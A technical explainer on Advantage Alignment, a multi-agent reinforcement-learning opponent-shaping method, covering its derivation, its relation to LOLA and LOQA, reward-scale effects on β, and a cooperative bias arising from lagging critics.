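# The cooperative bias of Advantage Alignment in multi-agent policy gradients

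## Background: learning agents, social dilemmas and advantages

Advantage Alignment is a reinforcement-learning method for several agents whose goals partly conflict. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), at Mila and the University of Montreal, introduced it in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The method is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its own behaviour changes what the other learners, its co-players, will learn. The papers often say "opponent" even when nobody is an adversary. An ordinary agent makes an action more likely when the action's advantage is positive, meaning that the outcome was better for the agent than average. An Advantage Alignment agent adds its co-players' advantages to its own, after multiplying theirs by a weight computed from its own past advantages.

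Advantage Alignment multiplies one agent's advantages by another's, and it is not obvious why this should favour joint gains. An advantage is a distance from an average, so a weight made of advantages should average zero rather than favour the co-players' interests. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (February 2026) offer a partial explanation in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*. They argue that the weight is positive on average early in training, because the agents' learned estimates of future reward lag behind their improving behaviour, and that this gives the method a cooperative bias. Assessing this argument requires some game theory and more reinforcement learning.

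### The game

The setting is a Markov game. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and every agent picks an action. The state and the agents' joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$ determine each agent $i$'s reward $r^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent tries to maximise the expected value of its discounted return, the sum of $\gamma^t r^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ over all steps, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Advantage Alignment is meant for general-sum games, in which the payoffs do not add up to a constant, so joint gains are possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

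The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the co-player's second:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection yields a higher payoff whether the co-player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which individually rational play leaves everyone worse off than mutual cooperation. The 2026 paper by Duque and colleagues formalizes this idea as two conditions, both of which the matrix meets. The cooperative outcome has a higher total payoff than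 the equilibrium (6 against 2), and a player facing cooperators gains by defecting (5 against 3).

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same players meet repeatedly and each can base its move on earlier rounds, which changes the incentives. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a selfish agent that always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns 3 per round, for a discounted return of $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. Always defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a return of $5 + 9 = 14$. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a return of about 26.3. So the selfish agent should cooperate, and with this matrix the same holds for any $\gamma$ above two thirds. Against a co-player that always defects, however, cooperating lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual tit-for-tat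 and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria of the repeated game, and equilibrium theory alone does not determine which one a pair of learners will reach.

### Advantages and how agents estimate them

An agent's policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid s)$ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and learning means adjusting the policy's parameters $\theta^i$, usually the weights of a neural network. Two quantities guide the adjustment. The value $V^i(s)$ is the return agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ when everyone follows their current policy. The action value $Q^i(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the return it can expect when the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ comes first and everyone follows their policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

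$$A^i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q^i(s, \mathbf{a}) - V^i(s).$$

Since $V^i$ is the average of $Q^i$ over the actions that the current policies produce, a correct advantage averages zero in every state. The policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to $\theta^i$ raise the agent's expected return fastest, is

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} V^i = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t) \cdot A^i_t\big].$$

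Here $A^i_t$ is short for the advantage at step $t$. Following the gradient makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this does. Let both players cooperate half the time in a single round. Each then earns 2.25 on average, and subtracting that from the payoffs gives the advantages:

| Agent, co-player | Agent's advantage | Co-player's advantage | Sum |
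|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | +0.75 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| cooperate, defect | −2.25 | +2.75 | +0.50 |
| defect, cooperate | +2.75 | −2.25 | +0.50 |
| defect, defect | −1.25 | −1.25 | −2.50 |

The agent's own advantage averages −0.75 when it cooperates and +0.75 when it defects, so the gradient pushes it towards defection. The co-player's advantage averages +1.75 when the agent cooperates and −1.75 when it defects, but an agent that learns only from its own advantage doesn't account for this larger, opposite effect.

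In most games nobody can compute the advantages exactly, so agents estimate them with the help of a critic, a learned function $\hat V^i$ that predicts how much future reward the agent can expect from a state. The basic building block is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the critic's prediction for the current state with the reward received plus the prediction for the next state. If the critic is correct, the expected TD error for a given state and action equals the advantage, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

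If the critic is wrong, the error goes into the estimate. Suppose two agents cooperate in every round of the iterated game with $\gamma = 0.9$. The true value is 30, and a correct critic gives a TD error of $3 + 0.9 \times 30 - 30 = 0$, as it should, because nothing out of the ordinary happened. Now suppose the critic's estimate is only 27, perhaps because it learned from earlier episodes with more defection in them. The TD error becomes

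$$3 + 0.9 \times 27 - 27 = 0.3.$$

The agent took the same action and received the same reward as always, yet the action looks better than average. In general, a critic that underestimates every state's value by $e$ adds $(1-\gamma)e$ to every TD error.

Most of the experiments with Advantage Alignment combine many TD errors by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues:

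$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights on later TD errors shrink. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the present TD error and relies entirely on the critic for later rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the discounted sum of the actual rewards minus the critic's estimate for the present state. Actual rewards are noisy, so practitioners choose a value in between; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 0.95 as a common choice. In the example above, every TD error is 0.3, and GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ adds them up to about 2.07. With $\lambda = 1$ the result is 3, the critic's whole error, so longer sums accumulate more of the offset instead of removing it.

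In ordinary policy-gradient learning, adding the same amount to the advantage of every action in a state leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because an agent cannot make all its actions more likely at once. The $\lambda = 1$ estimate therefore gives an unbiased gradient however poor the critic is. This argument does not hold when the inflated estimate multiplies another agent's advantage, as it does in Advantage Alignment.

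Many of the agents discussed here train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed so that an agent can take several gradient steps on the same batch of experience. PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving the policy further in one update does not improve the training objective.

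### Why independent learners tend to defect

An independent learner follows its own policy gradient and treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. Without memory, such learners can be expected to learn to defect. With the matrix above, an agent whose co-player cooperates with probability $q$ gains $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$ by defecting, which is positive for every $q$. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) study a population of memoryless learners in a version of the game where the gain from defecting is constant. They prove that the population converges on average to pure defection, whether agents keep the same partner or draw a new one each round. The population avoids this outcome under a rule such as staying with a partner only after mutual cooperation, and only if the agents differ enough from one another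 at the start.

Agents with memory can learn tit-for-tat, but independent learners mostly don't. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) let pairs of agents condition on the previous round and gave them exact gradients, which ruled out gradient noise as an explanation. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, the independent learners ended at an average of −1.98 per step, which means they both defected almost all the time. The paper's own method, LOLA, adds a term for the effect of one agent's policy on the co-player's next learning step. Agents trained with LOLA averaged −1.06.

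The model in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows why selfish agents can learn to defect. Each round, a player can pay a cost $c$ to give the other a benefit $b$. Let $r$ be how much more likely the co-player is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects. A unit of extra cooperation costs the agent $c$ and brings back $br$, so the selfish gradient points towards cooperation only when $r$ exceeds $c/b$. Policies that have not yet learned to respond to one another have an $r$ near zero, so both agents learn to defect, and then there is little cooperation left to reciprocate.

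This tendency has exceptions. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 such learners with $c/b = 1/2$. When all had the same learning rate, the population converged to unconditional defection. When the learning rates varied widely around the same mean, it approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives some defections. The slow learners had kept their high reciprocity long enough for cooperation to become beneficial. Still, most experiments with independent learners find defection, and the pattern extends beyond small networks. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models from several families on their own rewards in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. All the models started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it.

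### Summed rewards and their cost

The direct remedy is summed-reward training, which replaces each agent's reward with the total of all agents' rewards, $\sum_j r^j$. Values and action values are expected sums of rewards, so they add up across agents, and so do the advantages. Each agent therefore learns from $\sum_j A^j$, shown in the last column of the table of advantages. This sum averages +1 when the agent cooperates and −1 when it defects, so the gradient now favors cooperation instead of defection. The dilemma is gone, because the total payoff is higher when the agent cooperates, whether the co-player cooperates (6 against 5) or defects (5 against 2).

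Retaliating against a defector lowers the total reward from 5 to 2 a round, so an agent trained on summed rewards has an incentive to keep cooperating even though it earns 0 and the defector earns 5. Duque and colleagues saw this in their 2024 experiments with a negotiation game, in which two agents divide items they value differently. PPO agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other, but they never learned to retaliate against PPO agents trained on their own rewards, which exploited them.

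Piche and colleagues measured the same weakness in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two language-model agents exchange messages and then propose how to divide coins. Agents trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 each per round when paired with each other, close to the maximum. Agents trained on their own rewards earned 27.5 with each other. In mixed pairs, the cooperators earned 17.5 and the defectors 50.6. From the defector's payoff down to the exploited cooperator's, these results follow the same order as the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, although 50.6 is only slightly higher than 49.9. To do well with both kinds of partner, an agent has to take its co-player's gains into account under some conditions and disregard them under others. Advantage Alignment makes this depend on how well the agent itself has done so far.

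## How the transformed advantage is derived

An agent that treats its co-players as fixed has no use for their advantages. But if its behaviour changes theirs, it can use those advantages to reward them for actions that help it. The derivation of Advantage Alignment turns this idea into a gradient, using two approximations and one unexplained discount.

### From imagined learning steps to action values

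Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping with LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that the co-player is about to take one ordinary policy-gradient step, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, where $\eta$ is a step size. It then maximises the return it expects after that step, which for a small step is approximately

$$V^1 + (\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^\top\,\Delta\theta^2,$$

with $V^1$ and its gradient taken at the current policies.

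What the co-player learns depends on how the agent plays, so $\Delta\theta^2$ is a function of $\theta^1$ and the agent can differentiate through it. This adds a term to the agent's gradient:

$$\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The first factor measures how much the agent gains when the co-player moves in a given direction. The second derivative measures how a change in the agent's policy alters the direction in which the co-player learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA agents cooperated in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma because they learned tit-for-tat.

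LOLA is computationally demanding because it needs second derivatives, and it also requires the co-player's parameters or a model of them. It predicts the co-player's next learning step by assuming that the co-player is an independent learner, so the prediction is wrong when that assumption fails. According to *COLA* (2022), when two LOLA agents play each other, each computes its update as if it will shape the other, without accounting for the other's shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to a similar problem and proposes a more stable variant.

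*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) removed the imagined learning step. It assumes that the co-player picks actions according to their action values. Those values depend on what the agent does next, so the agent can influence the co-player by changing what each action earns. The method needs only first derivatives. In the Coin Game, a small grid world where two agents compete for coins, LOQA agents trained in two hours, while the agents of *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* took eight. On grids larger than three by three, only LOQA, of the three shaping methods tested, passed the paper's strictest threshold. Advantage Alignment starts from the same premise and derives the resulting gradient by hand.

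### The two assumptions

Duque and colleagues assume, first, that every agent learns to maximise its own expected return, and second, that a co-player chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of $\beta$ times their action values. For agent 1 facing co-player 2, the second assumption reads

$$\pi^2(a^2 \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^2(s,a^2)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^2(s,a')\big)},$$

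where $Q^2(s,a^2)$ is the co-player's action value, averaged over what the agent might do at the same moment. This rule is a softmax. At $\beta = 0$ the co-player acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always takes the best action. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the co-player picks it 57% of the time at $\beta = 0.3$ and 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$.

The softmax describes how the co-player responds to a given set of action values. The derivation also assumes that the co-player maximises its return, so that it keeps adjusting its policy as updates to the agent's policy change those values.

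Neither assumption is exactly true of the agents in the experiments. A PPO agent moves gradually towards actions with higher value and does not set its probabilities by a softmax over action values. Aghajohari and colleagues say the main limitation of LOQA is that it cannot shape co-players whose behaviour does not follow an action-value function, such as a program that always defects. An agent can still protect itself against such a program, but cannot change how it behaves.

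### From the assumptions to the formula

The policy gradient comes from differentiating the log-probability of a whole sequence of play, which contains the log-probabilities of both players' actions. Normally the co-player's part drops out because $\pi^2$ does not depend on $\theta^1$. Under the softmax assumption it does depend on $\theta^1$, through $Q^2$, and the gradient gains a second term:

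$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A^1_t \big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^1(a^1_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^2(a^2_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second is the shaping term. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^2(a^2_t \mid s_t) = \beta\Big(\nabla_{\theta^1} Q^2(s_t,a^2_t) - \sum_{a'} \pi^2(a' \mid s_t)\, \nabla_{\theta^1} Q^2(s_t,a')\Big).$$

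The subtracted sum comes from the softmax's denominator, the normaliser, and Duque and colleagues drop it. The sum is the same whichever action the co-player took, and correct advantages average zero in every state, so multiplying the two gives nothing in expectation. The step is therefore harmless with correct advantages, though not with a wrong critic, a point that becomes important for the cooperative bias. The shaping term is now

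$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t A^1_t\, \nabla_{\theta^1} Q^2(s_t,a^2_t)\Big].$$

The next step expands the co-player's action value into its immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q^2(s_t,a^2_t) = \mathbb{E}_{a^1 \sim \pi^1}\big[\, r^2(s_t,a^1,a^2_t) + \gamma V^2(s_{t+1})\,\big].$$

Duque and colleagues differentiate the value of the next state and leave the immediate reward out. What they keep is the ordinary policy gradient with the co-player's advantage in place of the agent's own, or in other words the direction in which the agent would change its later behaviour if it wanted to help the co-player:

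$$\nabla_{\theta^1} Q^2(s_t,a^2_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t} A^2_k\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^1(a^1_k \mid s_k)\Big].$$

Substituting this into the shaping term multiplies each of the agent's advantages by every later advantage of the co-player. If the terms are then grouped by the agent's action they apply to, with $t$ now standing for the later step and $k$ for the earlier ones, the result is

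$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \Big(\sum_{k<t} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^1(a^1_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This has the form of a policy gradient in which the agent's past advantages, added up, multiply the co-player's present advantage. Duque and colleagues have exactly this undiscounted sum in the first version of their paper, from June 2024, with $\beta$ implicitly equal to 1. The 2025 version discounts the sum, and this is the form that later work uses. The past-advantage weight is

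$$W_t = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

and the transformed advantage, which replaces $A^1_t$ in the policy gradient, is

$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, W_t\, A^2_t.$$

The discount inside $W$ does not follow from the derivation, because tracking the exponents carefully gives every past advantage the same weight. In the 2025 derivation, the last line before the reordering has a different exponent, which would give the oldest advantages the most weight, whereas the final formula gives them the least. The discount is still a sensible design choice. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an advantage from ten steps ago counts for 0.35 of its original size, so the agent responds mainly to recent events.

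### What the missing reward would do

The immediate reward $r^2(s_t,a^1,a^2_t)$ depends on the agent's action at the same step. The agent draws that action from $\pi^1$, so the expected reward changes with $\theta^1$. The distribution of the next state also changes with $\theta^1$, because the next state depends partly on the same action.

Omitting the immediate reward is valid in the 2024 version because the co-player's action value there takes the agent's current action as given, and the immediate reward cannot change once both actions are fixed. But the softmax then describes a co-player that responds to an action it has not yet seen, which makes little sense when both players move at once. The 2025 version averages over the agent's action, which is more realistic but makes the omission an approximation. Replacing the average over possible continuations with the sequence the agents actually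 played also becomes inexact, because that sequence began with a particular action by the agent.

A calculation with the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix from the background section shows how much the reward matters. Let both players cooperate half the time in a single round. The co-player's cooperation then gives the agent an average advantage of +1.75, and its defection −1.75. If $p$ is the agent's probability of cooperating, the co-player earns $3p$ by cooperating and $1 + 4p$ by defecting. So when the agent cooperates more, defection becomes relatively more attractive to the co-player. The missing part of the shaping term, as a derivative with respect to $p$, is

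$$\beta \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.75 \times (3 - 4) = -0.875\,\beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.3$ this is about −0.26, compared with −1.5 for the agent's ordinary gradient, so omitting it makes the method favour cooperation slightly more in this game than its assumptions imply. In a game where the agent's help benefits the co-player equally whatever the co-player does, the two effects are equal and the omitted part is zero.

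### How later kindness rewards earlier help

Suppose the co-player's action at step $k$ benefits the agent, so that $A^1_k$ is positive. The added term then makes the agent more likely to take actions at later steps that are good for the co-player. This raises the co-player's return from its helpful action, so a co-player that follows its action values will repeat that action. If the co-player's action harms the agent instead, the added term makes the agent more likely to take later actions that are bad for the co-player, which lowers the co-player's return from the harmful action and discourages it from repeating that action.

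Aghajohari and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two players who start out acting at random in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent copies the co-player's last move more often, cooperation becomes worth more to the co-player and defection worth less. This change moves the agent toward tit-for-tat, and the co-player learns to cooperate with it.

The effect of the added term on the agent's present action depends on the signs of the two factors. The names are those of the 2024 paper:

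| | Co-player's present advantage positive | Co-player's present advantage negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's past good ($W > 0$)** | action becomes more likely ("cooperative") | action becomes less likely ("empathetic") |
| **Agent's past bad ($W < 0$)** | action becomes less likely ("vengeful") | action becomes more likely ("spiteful") |

The agent therefore favours actions that help the co-player and avoids those that hurt it when things have gone well for the agent so far, and does the opposite when they have gone badly. Duque and colleagues in 2024 called the spiteful case, in which harming the co-player is reinforced, counterintuitive and suggested that it works as a deterrent, like mutually assured destruction. The derivation supports this reading because the harm lowers the value of whatever the co-player did earlier.

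The table describes only the added term, which the agent's own advantage can outweigh. Both terms appear in the second round of an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players have so far cooperated half the time regardless of history, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$. When the agent cooperates, its own advantage is −0.75 on average and the co-player's is +1.75.

| First round (agent, co-player) | Agent's advantage in it | $W$ | Added term for cooperating now | Transformed advantage of cooperating now |
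|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | +0.75 | +0.68 | +0.32 | −0.43 |
| cooperate, defect | −2.25 | −2.03 | −0.96 | −1.71 |
| defect, cooperate | +2.75 | +2.48 | +1.17 | +0.42 |
| defect, defect | −1.25 | −1.13 | −0.53 | −1.28 |

The values for defecting are the same with opposite signs. An agent that remembers the previous round quickly learns to defect after the co-player has defected, but learns to defect much more slowly, or not at all, after the co-player has cooperated. Its policy begins to depend on what the co-player did, a form of reciprocity that independent learners fail to develop in time.

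In the third row, the agent treats the co-player best after exploiting its cooperation, because that is when the agent did best. $W$ measures how well the agent has done, not whether the co-player was responsible. In this example, the sign of $W$ still matches the co-player's behavior, because the agent's advantage is positive exactly when the co-player cooperated. In a game with more randomness, the agent may reward or punish a co-player for luck.

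### Several co-players, PPO and the implemented variant

With more than two players, the agent's gradient gains one shaping term for each co-player, and the same steps lead to

$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\, W^i_t \sum_{j \ne i} A^j_t, \qquad W^i_t = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^i_k.$$

Duque and colleagues use this formula in their 2026 paper on investment. It multiplies every co-player's advantage by the same weight $W^i_t$, so the agent treats them all alike, regardless of which ones helped or harmed it.

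Because the method only changes the advantage, it fits into existing algorithms. In the PPO version, Proximal Advantage Alignment, the agent maximises PPO's usual clipped objective with $A^*$ in place of the advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\rho_t A^*_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A^*_t\}\big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio that PPO clips and $\epsilon$ sets the clipping range. Duque and colleagues tried this and the plain version, which simply adds the shaping term to the policy gradient. The plain version did better in the Coin Game and in their negotiation game, and the PPO version did better in Commons Harvest, a larger game about a shared stock of apples.

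The agent needs to estimate its co-players' advantages. The algorithm does this by training a separate critic on the co-player's rewards, so the agent has to observe those rewards. A LessWrong post, *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, points out that this is demanding, because the agent can't easily check whether its estimate of the co-player's values is accurate. In self-play this is mostly not a problem, since one program runs all the players and can access every reward.

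The formula that the authors derived is also not quite the one they ran. In an appendix, Duque and colleagues explain that their implementation replaces the discounts with a division by $1+t$:

$$\frac{1}{1+t}\Big(\sum_{k<t} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t.$$

According to the paper, dividing by $1+t$ instead of discounting works better in practice. It makes the weight roughly the average of the agent's past advantages, with old and recent ones counting equally, so the agent forgives more slowly than under the discounted formula. It also changes the size of the weight. If the agent's advantage is 0.1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted $W$ approaches 0.9, while the average approaches 0.1, so the same $\beta$ has a quite different effect in the two variants. The paper's settings for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game also list a discount factor of 0.9 specifically for Advantage Alignment,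 which the version that divides by $1+t$ does not use. This makes it hard to tell from the paper alone which weighting produced which result.

### Why β depends on the scale of the rewards

Suppose that a designer multiplies all rewards in a game by a positive number $k$, for instance by counting in cents instead of dollars. The game is strategically the same. Every advantage grows by a factor of $k$, and so does $W$. The added term contains a product of the two and grows by $k^2$:

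$$A^{*}_t \;\longrightarrow\; k\,A^1_t + k^2\,\beta\gamma\, W_t\, A^2_t.$$

The co-player's advantage now counts $k$ times as much relative to the agent's own advantage. In the worked example above, the transformed advantage of cooperating after mutual cooperation was −0.43. If all payoffs are ten times as large and $\beta$ stays at 0.3, the agent's own part becomes −7.5 and the added part becomes +31.9, for a total of +24.4. The agent now learns to cooperate where it previously learned to defect, although only the game's units have changed.

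If all rewards are multiplied by $k$, the designer has to divide $\beta$ by $k$ to keep the behaviour the same. Under the softmax assumption, $\beta$ multiplies an action value in the exponent, which has to be a pure number, so $\beta$ is measured in units of one over reward. Dividing each player's advantages by their standard deviation before combining them would also remove the dependence on reward scale.

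Reported values of $\beta$ are therefore not comparable across games. Duque and colleagues used 0.3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3.0 in the negotiation game. In the derivation, $\beta$ stands for how sharply the co-players respond to their action values, but in practice it is a setting to tune, and the reported values do not measure that response. Reward scale also matters between players, because if one co-player's rewards are in larger units than another's, its advantages dominate the sum in the formula for several players.

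### How the method relates to LOQA and LOLA

Duque and colleagues state two theorems that connect Advantage Alignment to its predecessors. They also state a theorem on Nash equilibria, which the exact calculations in small games will test.

The one on LOQA keeps the softmax assumption. LOQA differentiates only the value of the action that the co-player actually took and treats the values of its other actions as constants. The gradient of the log-probability then becomes

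$$\big(1 - \tilde\pi^2(a^2_t \mid s_t)\big)\, \nabla_{\theta^1} Q^2(s_t,a^2_t),$$

where $\tilde\pi^2$ is LOQA's estimate of the co-player's policy. According to the theorem, LOQA's shaping term is that of Advantage Alignment with each past advantage $A^1_k$ multiplied by $1 - \tilde\pi^2(a^2_k \mid s_k)$. The algebra behind this factor is sound, although the theorem inherits the approximations of the derivation.

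The factor changes from step to step, so the two methods differ. If a co-player cooperates 95% of the time, LOQA multiplies the agent's advantage by 0.05 in rounds where the co-player cooperates and by 0.95 in rounds where it defects. This is reasonable because the agent can do little to make an action more likely when the co-player already takes it almost every time. Advantage Alignment uses both advantages at full size, so it still responds to cooperation that it can no longer increase by much.

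The theorem on LOLA is on much weaker ground. It assumes that the gradients $\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(a^2 \mid s)$, taken over all states and actions, form an orthonormal basis, meaning that they all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Under this assumption, it states that LOLA's shaping term is

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \Big(\sum_{k \ge t} d_{\gamma,k-t}\, \gamma^{k-t} A^1_k\, A^2_{k-t}\Big) \nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^1(a^1_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

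where $\beta$ is now the step size of the imagined learner and $d$ measures how often play reaches a given state and pair of actions. Products of the two players' advantages do appear, but with different timing. For the agent's action at step 5, the formula pairs the agent's advantage at step 5 with the co-player's at step 0, then step 6 with step 1, and so on. Advantage Alignment pairs the agent's earlier advantages with the co-player's present one.

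The assumption cannot hold for any policy that gives every action some probability. The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero:

$$\sum_{a^2} \pi^2(a^2 \mid s)\, \nabla_{\theta^2}\log \pi^2(a^2 \mid s) = 0.$$

Vectors at right angles cannot cancel like this. With two actions, such as cooperating and defecting, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

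The proof has two further problems. First, it expands the product $(a_0 + \dots + a_t)(b_0 + \dots + b_t)$ but keeps only the terms $a_i b_j$ with $i + j \le t$. This drops $a_1 b_1$ when $t = 1$ and almost half of all terms in long episodes, and it causes the strange timing in the theorem. Second, the proof differentiates the wrong part of LOLA's objective. The full derivative has two second-order terms, one with $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ and one with $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$. Foerster and colleagues kept the first, which describes how the agent changes what the co-player learns. The theorem is about the second, which they deliberately dropped and which describes how the agent should adapt to a learning step that it takes as given. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* restored that term, so the theorem would be more relevant to its method than to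 LOLA.

The 2024 version by Duque and colleagues used LOLA's own term without needing the orthonormality assumption, but its proof counts some pairs of steps more than once. A looser connection between LOLA and Advantage Alignment still holds. LOLA's term multiplies $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, an average involving the agent's advantages, by a second derivative that one can write in terms of the co-player's advantages. Both methods therefore combine the two players' advantages to compute how the agent can influence the co-player. But LOLA multiplies two separate averages, while Advantage Alignment multiplies individual advantages from the same sequence of play. According to the LessWrong post, the theorem means that differentiating through the co-player's learning step is equivalent to weighting the agent's update by the players' shared history, but the proofs do not establish this equivalence.

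## Splitting the transformed advantage into a cooperative bias and a zero-mean term

The past-advantage weight $W$ determines how much an agent's learning takes its co-players' interests into account. It varies within an episode and between episodes, but it also has an average, which affects learning differently from the variation around it. Duque and colleagues separate the two in their 2026 paper on investment. They define $b^i$ as the mean of agent $i$'s weight when everyone follows their current policies:

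$$b^i = \mathbb{E}\big[W^i_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^i_k\Big].$$

Writing $W$ as $b + (W - b)$ in the transformed advantage gives

$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \underbrace{\beta\gamma\, b^i \sum_{j\ne i} A^j_t}_{\text{cooperative bias}} + \underbrace{\beta\gamma\,\big(W^i_t - b^i\big) \sum_{j\ne i} A^j_t}_{\text{zero-mean term}}.$$

This split is only a way of reading the formula, since the algorithm never computes $b$ and the two parts add up to the same transformed advantage for any $b$. The paper's "biased part" combines the cooperative bias with the agent's own advantage, and its "unbiased part" is the zero-mean term. If the advantages are correct, $b$ is zero, but a critic that lags behind an improving policy can make it positive.

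In the plain policy gradient, the contributions of the three terms add up. In the PPO version, they add up only at the first gradient step on a batch. After that, whether PPO clips an action depends on the sign of the whole transformed advantage, so the terms no longer act separately.

### The cooperative bias as reward sharing

Let $\kappa = \beta\gamma b^i$. The agent's own advantage and the cooperative bias then add up to $A^i + \kappa \sum_{j\ne i} A^j$. Now consider an agent that trains on the combined reward $r^i + \kappa\sum_{j\ne i} r^j$. Advantages add up in the same proportions as rewards, as they do in summed-reward training, so this agent's advantage is

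$$A^{\kappa}(s,\mathbf{a}) = A^i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \kappa \sum_{j\ne i} A^j(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

An agent that learns from its own advantage plus the cooperative bias therefore follows the same gradient as an agent that receives a share $\kappa$ of every co-player's reward in addition to its own. At $\kappa = 1$, the right-hand side is the sum of all agents' advantages, which is what summed-reward training uses.

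The equivalence requires all the value functions to refer to the same policies and discount future rewards at the same rate. If an agent discounted its own rewards by 0.99 per step and its co-players' by 0.9, the values could still be added, but the sum would not be the value of any fixed mixture of rewards under a single discount. The discount inside $W$ can differ from the reward discount. In their investment experiments, Duque and colleagues used 0.99 for rewards and 0.9 for past advantages.

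Single-agent reinforcement learning uses the same property. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) splits the reward of a simulated lunar lander into components such as fuel use and a successful landing, and trains a separate value estimate for each. A designer can then change the weights of the components without changing what each estimate has to predict. Advantage Alignment has the same structure, with one critic per player and a weight $\kappa$ that can drift during training. But separately learned estimates can have different errors from a single estimate of the total. The simplest version in the paper did clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm with a single combined estimate, and needed two modifications to match it. So even at $\kappa = 1$, the equivalence is exact when the values are correct, but two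 training runs with learned critics may differ.

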